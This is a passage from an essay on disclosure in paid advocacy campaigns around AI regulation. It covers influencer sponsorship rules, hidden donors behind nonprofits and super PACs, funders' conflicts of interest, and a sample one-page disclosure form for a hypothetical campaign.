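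A political committee can also avoid the disclaimer by paying a person instead of a platform. In the explanation of its current rule, the FEC excludes payments to individuals to create or share political content. For example, a committee that buys space on a social network for a 30-second video must include a disclaimer, but it doesn't need one if it pays a popular user of the network to post the same video.

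In its *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025), Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants stricter rules on money in politics, asks the Federal Election Commission to require disclaimers on paid political content. It gives the example of a 2022 video in which the reality television star Nicole "Snooki" Polizzi teased a Senate candidate for moving from New Jersey to Pennsylvania. The video didn't disclose that his opponent's campaign had paid for it. In 2025, a group reportedly offered Democratic influencers 8,000 dollars a month if they kept the payments secret.

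When the FEC first exempted bloggers in 2006, it reasoned that political committees already report what they pay. The Campaign Legal Center replies that committees now tend to hire agencies, so the reports don't name the creators. The Biden and Harris campaign, for instance, reported paying nearly $4 million to one such agency. Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023) quotes the Republican commissioner Sean Cooksey, who called the exemption "a win for free speech on the internet". His argument has some force for an amateur who could break a complicated rule by accident, but less for a professional with an agency, who can add a one-line disclosure to a video without changing anything else.

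No new rule seems to have followed. The FEC generally needs four votes for major decisions, and JD Supra's *Federal Election Commission Poised to Regain Quorum* reports that it had too few members and was waiting for the Senate to confirm two more. Meanwhile, the agency Currant Social tells creators in its guidance, *FEC Disclosure for Political & Advocacy Content*, that whether and how to disclose political work is up to them, but that clients should never press them to hide it.

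In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority enforces a code that requires advertising to be recognisable as advertising. A creator's post generally counts as advertising if the sponsor pays for it and controls its content. A video that a nonprofit pays for may therefore fall outside the code if the creator has full control of the script. The code also excludes election advertising. Consumer law forbids hidden paid promotion too, but it covers goods and services, so it probably doesn't apply to a video that only argues for a new law. Parliament has banned political advertising on television and radio, including advertisements that aim to change the law, so ControlAI couldn't buy a television spot calling for a ban on superintelligence.

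YouTube asks creators to declare paid promotion and shows viewers a short notice, but the notice doesn't name the sponsor. Google and Meta publish libraries of political advertisements that give each advertiser's name and a range for how much it spent. The libraries cover ad space that a campaign buys from the platform, but not money it pays directly to a creator.

A sponsor's name may make a message less persuasive. Researchers who test a video in a survey should therefore show it with the sponsor label it will carry in public, or they may overestimate its effect.

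### The donors behind the sponsor

Even a clear label may name only an organisation viewers have never heard of. Many American advocacy groups are 501(c)(4) nonprofits, which can lobby freely and do some election work. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* explains that such a group doesn't have to report its donors, and that it doesn't have to reveal how much it has raised and spent until it files an annual return. Its payments for federal election advertisements and its contributions to political committees do become public.

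Innovation Council Action announced in March 2026 that it had $100 million to promote Donald Trump's AI agenda. Almost three months later, Transformer could find no record of any spending, but it did find that an officer of the group had filed to dissolve it and withdrawn the filing 11 minutes later. A spokesperson insisted that reports about the group's spending were accurate, but an outsider could not tell whether the $100 million existed.

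Advertising platforms' records sometimes reveal spending that campaigns don't disclose. Build American AI, another 501(c)(4), receives money from the industry-backed network Leading the Future and says it has signed up more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used Google and Meta data to show that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements that collected sign-ups. If every supporter came from those advertisements, each cost between $1 and $1.20. Buying a mailing list this way is legal and common, but legislators might take supporters who clicked on an advertisement about beating China less seriously than those who found the group themselves.

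Miotti and colleagues don't separate paid from unpaid impressions in ControlAI's list, so a reader can't tell how much of it came from advertising. ControlAI is a 501(c)(4) in the United States and a nonprofit, but not a registered charity, in Britain. It asks individuals for gifts of $100,000 or more and isn't set up to take smaller ones, so a handful of people could supply a large part of its budget. American law wouldn't require it to name them publicly.

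Viewers can learn little from a legally adequate disclaimer on an election advertisement. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. With money from Leading the Future, a committee called Think Big ran an advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", and another committee, American Mission, ran one calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Committees funded by the rival group Public First Action also supported candidates of both parties in Texas. None of these advertisements mentioned AI.

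Federal records list the donors to Leading the Future. Koltai counts 125 million dollars from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. Public First Action has received 40 million dollars from Anthropic, but as a 501(c)(4) it doesn't have to name any other donor. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total from AI companies and their executives and investors at over 180 million dollars. That total includes money from both Anthropic and Brockman, who support rival groups, so it is a poor measure of how much the industry has spent against regulation.

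### Who decides what the video says

The Future of Life Institute requires every creator it funds to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". This appears to be stricter than American law for messages that advertise no product. But creators choose the wording, and few viewers would see a line at the bottom of a video's description. The institute also influences what creators talk about by choosing which applications to fund. Since September 2026 it has given priority to videos on the industry's race to replace people, on emerging harms and on losing control of advanced AI. The institute doesn't say on its programme page whether staff review scripts.

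The Frame Fellowship requires 60% of fellows' work to concern AI's effects on society but doesn't prescribe a conclusion. The selection of fellows may still narrow the range of conclusions, since *Meet the Fellows*, which introduces the second cohort, lists past engagement with AI safety among the criteria. The prospect of funding may narrow it further. ControlAI was a partner in the first fellowship, according to an accepted fellow's request for funds on Manifund. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports that 60% of the fellows later received funding, contracts or partnerships from ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute, Seismic and others. A fellow who hopes for such a contract has a reason to please potential sponsors before anyone pays for a video, and a sponsorship label wouldn't reveal this.

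The fellow could solve the problem by mentioning the fellowship in later videos about AI. Under the FTC's advice on free gifts, a gamer who received a $60 game can probably stop mentioning it after a year, but someone who received a $50,000 car probably can't. Eight weeks of mentoring, studio space and funding in San Francisco is more like the car, so the fellow should probably keep mentioning it for more than a year.

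Miotti and colleagues describe ControlAI's 14 collaborations with creators as a mix of paid and free, but don't say which were paid. Hank Green's public doubts about extinction suggest that ControlAI didn't buy his opinion when it sponsored SciShow. They don't show who wrote the episode or whether ControlAI could ask for changes. ControlAI could disclose both in a sentence beside each video.

Journalists have more experience with this problem. The Tarbell Center, which pays the salaries of reporters who cover AI, gets part of its money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. When a Tarbell fellow at NBC News wrote about claims that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, including the institute, NBC disclosed the connection, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell says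 that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which reports on industry lobbying, so Transformer's readers should know about this funding too. In its *Editorial standards and ethics*, Transformer promises to disclose such relationships in stories about its funders, and rules out sponsorship. Readers can't verify a newsroom's independence, but a disclosure in the story lets them take the funding into account.

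Influencer campaigns that favour the AI industry seem to be much less open. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from November 2026, connects more than 80 influencers on X with at least two dozen AI-related campaigns. Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups, apparently organised the campaigns. Many of the articles the influencers promoted attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended sales of Nvidia's chips to China, and only three took a cautious view of AI. Most of the posts didn't mention payment, though one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI.

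The links in the posts passed through the same tracking address before reaching the article, and some of the final addresses listed Urban Legend as the source of the visit. This is good evidence that the firm tracked the posts, but much weaker evidence about who hired it. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic has an interest in the story because it belongs to the Midas Project, which campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies.

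### Conflicts of interest

When Austin Chen introduced the YouTube ranking, he acknowledged that videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that Manifund might start a fellowship for creators. Mox, which Manifund runs, then used viewer-minutes per dollar to advertise that fellowship. The same small group of people funded creators, measured their value and used the measurement to seek more creators to fund. This gave them an incentive to make AI safety videos look good as a category, though they don't seem to have favoured their own grantees, since Michaël Trazzi had a Manifund grant and scored badly.

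Trazzi complained in a comment on Abramovitch's post that he had privately warned Abramovitch about missing data, offered to help and suggested a delay, and that Abramovitch had refused. Abramovitch's public spreadsheet was a partial safeguard, because creators could find the errors in it. A rater can avoid such disputes by giving each creator a week to reply to a draft, then publishing any remaining disagreement beside the score. Having funders rate one another's grantees would be better still.

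Campaigns that evaluate their own work can also leave readers unsure of basic facts. In one passage of ControlAI's plan, Miotti and colleagues count 120 lawmakers who support their campaign, while elsewhere they count 110 or "over 110" in Britain. The difference is small and may come from supporters in other countries or from counts made on different dates. Since lawmakers support the statement publicly, ControlAI could explain the difference by attaching a dated list of supporters. The Harvard study had a more serious conflict of interest, because the speaker and the moderator analysed the effect of their own event.

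Donors can have conflicts of interest too. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that two of the movement's most influential donors, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient Giving, invested early in Anthropic. Political groups backed by other AI companies say that the regulation AI safety advocates want would favour Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he worries that many are too close to the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them. A donor's financial interest could therefore push a campaign towards proposals that help an AI company or away from ones that would hurt it. Viewers and other funders would probably want to know about a donor's shares in an AI company, even though the shares don't make the campaign's claims false.

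### Reasons to keep some of it private

Some donors have good reasons to fear publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that industry figures blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". People who fund either side might reasonably worry about their own homes. The US Supreme Court recognised this kind of risk in 1958, when it stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose members had faced threats and lost jobs. A nonprofit could withhold the names of donors at risk and still publish the size of its largest gifts and the share of its money that comes from people with a stake in AI companies. Safety is a much weaker reason for secrecy when a company or foundation spends millions to change the law.

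Keeping prices secret helps a sponsor negotiate. If ControlAI revealed what it paid for the SciShow episode, the next creator with a similar audience might refuse to take less. But a small nonprofit buying its first sponsorship may not know whether $30,000 is a lot. Publishing a price range would help it without revealing the price of any one contract. According to the Campaign Legal Center, Priorities USA, a committee that supported Kamala Harris, said in 2024 that it expected to pay $5,000 to $15,000 per post. A sponsor could also publish the total it spent on several contracts after they have ended.

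If a campaign discloses which message worked in which state, its opponents can prepare a reply. They can also quote a failed test as proof that the public doesn't care. But opponents can already get much of this information, since Koltai and Transformer pieced together other groups' campaigns from public records. Waiting until a campaign is over removes most of the data's tactical value to opponents. Publishing failed tests will sometimes embarrass a group, but readers have little reason to believe the successes reported by a group that never reports a failure.

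If a funder publishes its metric, creators will be tempted to game it. Abramovitch assumes that people watch a third of a video, so stretching a ten-minute video to twenty minutes doubles its estimated viewing time even if nobody watches any longer. Keeping the metric secret would delay this, but creators would soon guess it from the grants funders made, and they couldn't correct mistakes in a score they had never seen. A funder could instead publish the method and keep secret which videos it will test. If it pays for additional people persuaded and measures them against a comparison group, padding a video won't help. A creator could still persuade more people by making false claims, so the funder should also check accuracy.

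### A one-page disclosure form

The form in this table describes an invented campaign and gives readers enough information to recalculate the main result. Before the campaign began, the nonprofit recruited 12,000 people through a general survey and used a computer to put a random half of them on its advertising list, which had a million names in all.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Campaign | A two-minute online video about extinction risk from AI, shown in April and May |
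| Plan and forecast | Public since 1 March. Forecast: 40,000 additional people persuaded |
| Full cost | 600,000 dollars: advertising 270,000; production 40,000, including 10,000 for an abandoned first version; paid staff time 80,000; unpaid time 10,000; testing 200,000 |
| Paid reach | 30 million impressions to about 600,000 people, or 50 each |
| Organic reach | 250,000 views, not included in the result |
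| Outcome wording | "What is the percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100?" An answer of 10 or more, three months after the campaign, counts as persuaded |
| Comparison group | 6,000 survey respondents kept off the list at random, against 6,000 on it. In each group, 4,800 answered the second survey |
| Result | 54.5% on the list and 52.0% off it: 2.5 points, or 25,000 people in a million |
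| Uncertainty | 0.5 to 4.5 points, or 5,000 to 45,000 people. Survey respondents may differ from other people on the list |
| Cost per additional person persuaded | 24 dollars (13 to 120). Without testing: 16 dollars (9 to 80) |
| Null results | AI as a top-two issue: up 0.3 points (−0.7 to 1.3). Abandoned version, in a survey experiment with 1,000 people per group: down 0.5 points (−4.9 to 3.9) |
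| Sponsors | One foundation, 500,000 dollars; 60 individuals, 90,000 dollars in total, none above 5,000 |
| Label and editorial control | The nonprofit's name on screen throughout. The narrator received 15,000 dollars and had the final say on the script |
| Conflicts | The foundation's founder owns shares in an AI company. A university team ran the test for a fee and could publish without the nonprofit's approval |

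The campaign persuaded fewer people than the nonprofit had forecast, although the forecast of 40,000 is within the margin of error. Donors can also use the form to answer questions that the nonprofit didn't ask. For example, if a donor wants to show the finished video to another million similar people, the relevant cost is the $270,000 of advertising, or $10.80 per additional person persuaded, as long as the new viewers respond the same way and advertising prices don't rise.

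A nonprofit that can't afford a trial can still fill in most of the form. For the hypothetical $10,000 video, it would write "none" under comparison group and leave blank the cost per additional person persuaded.
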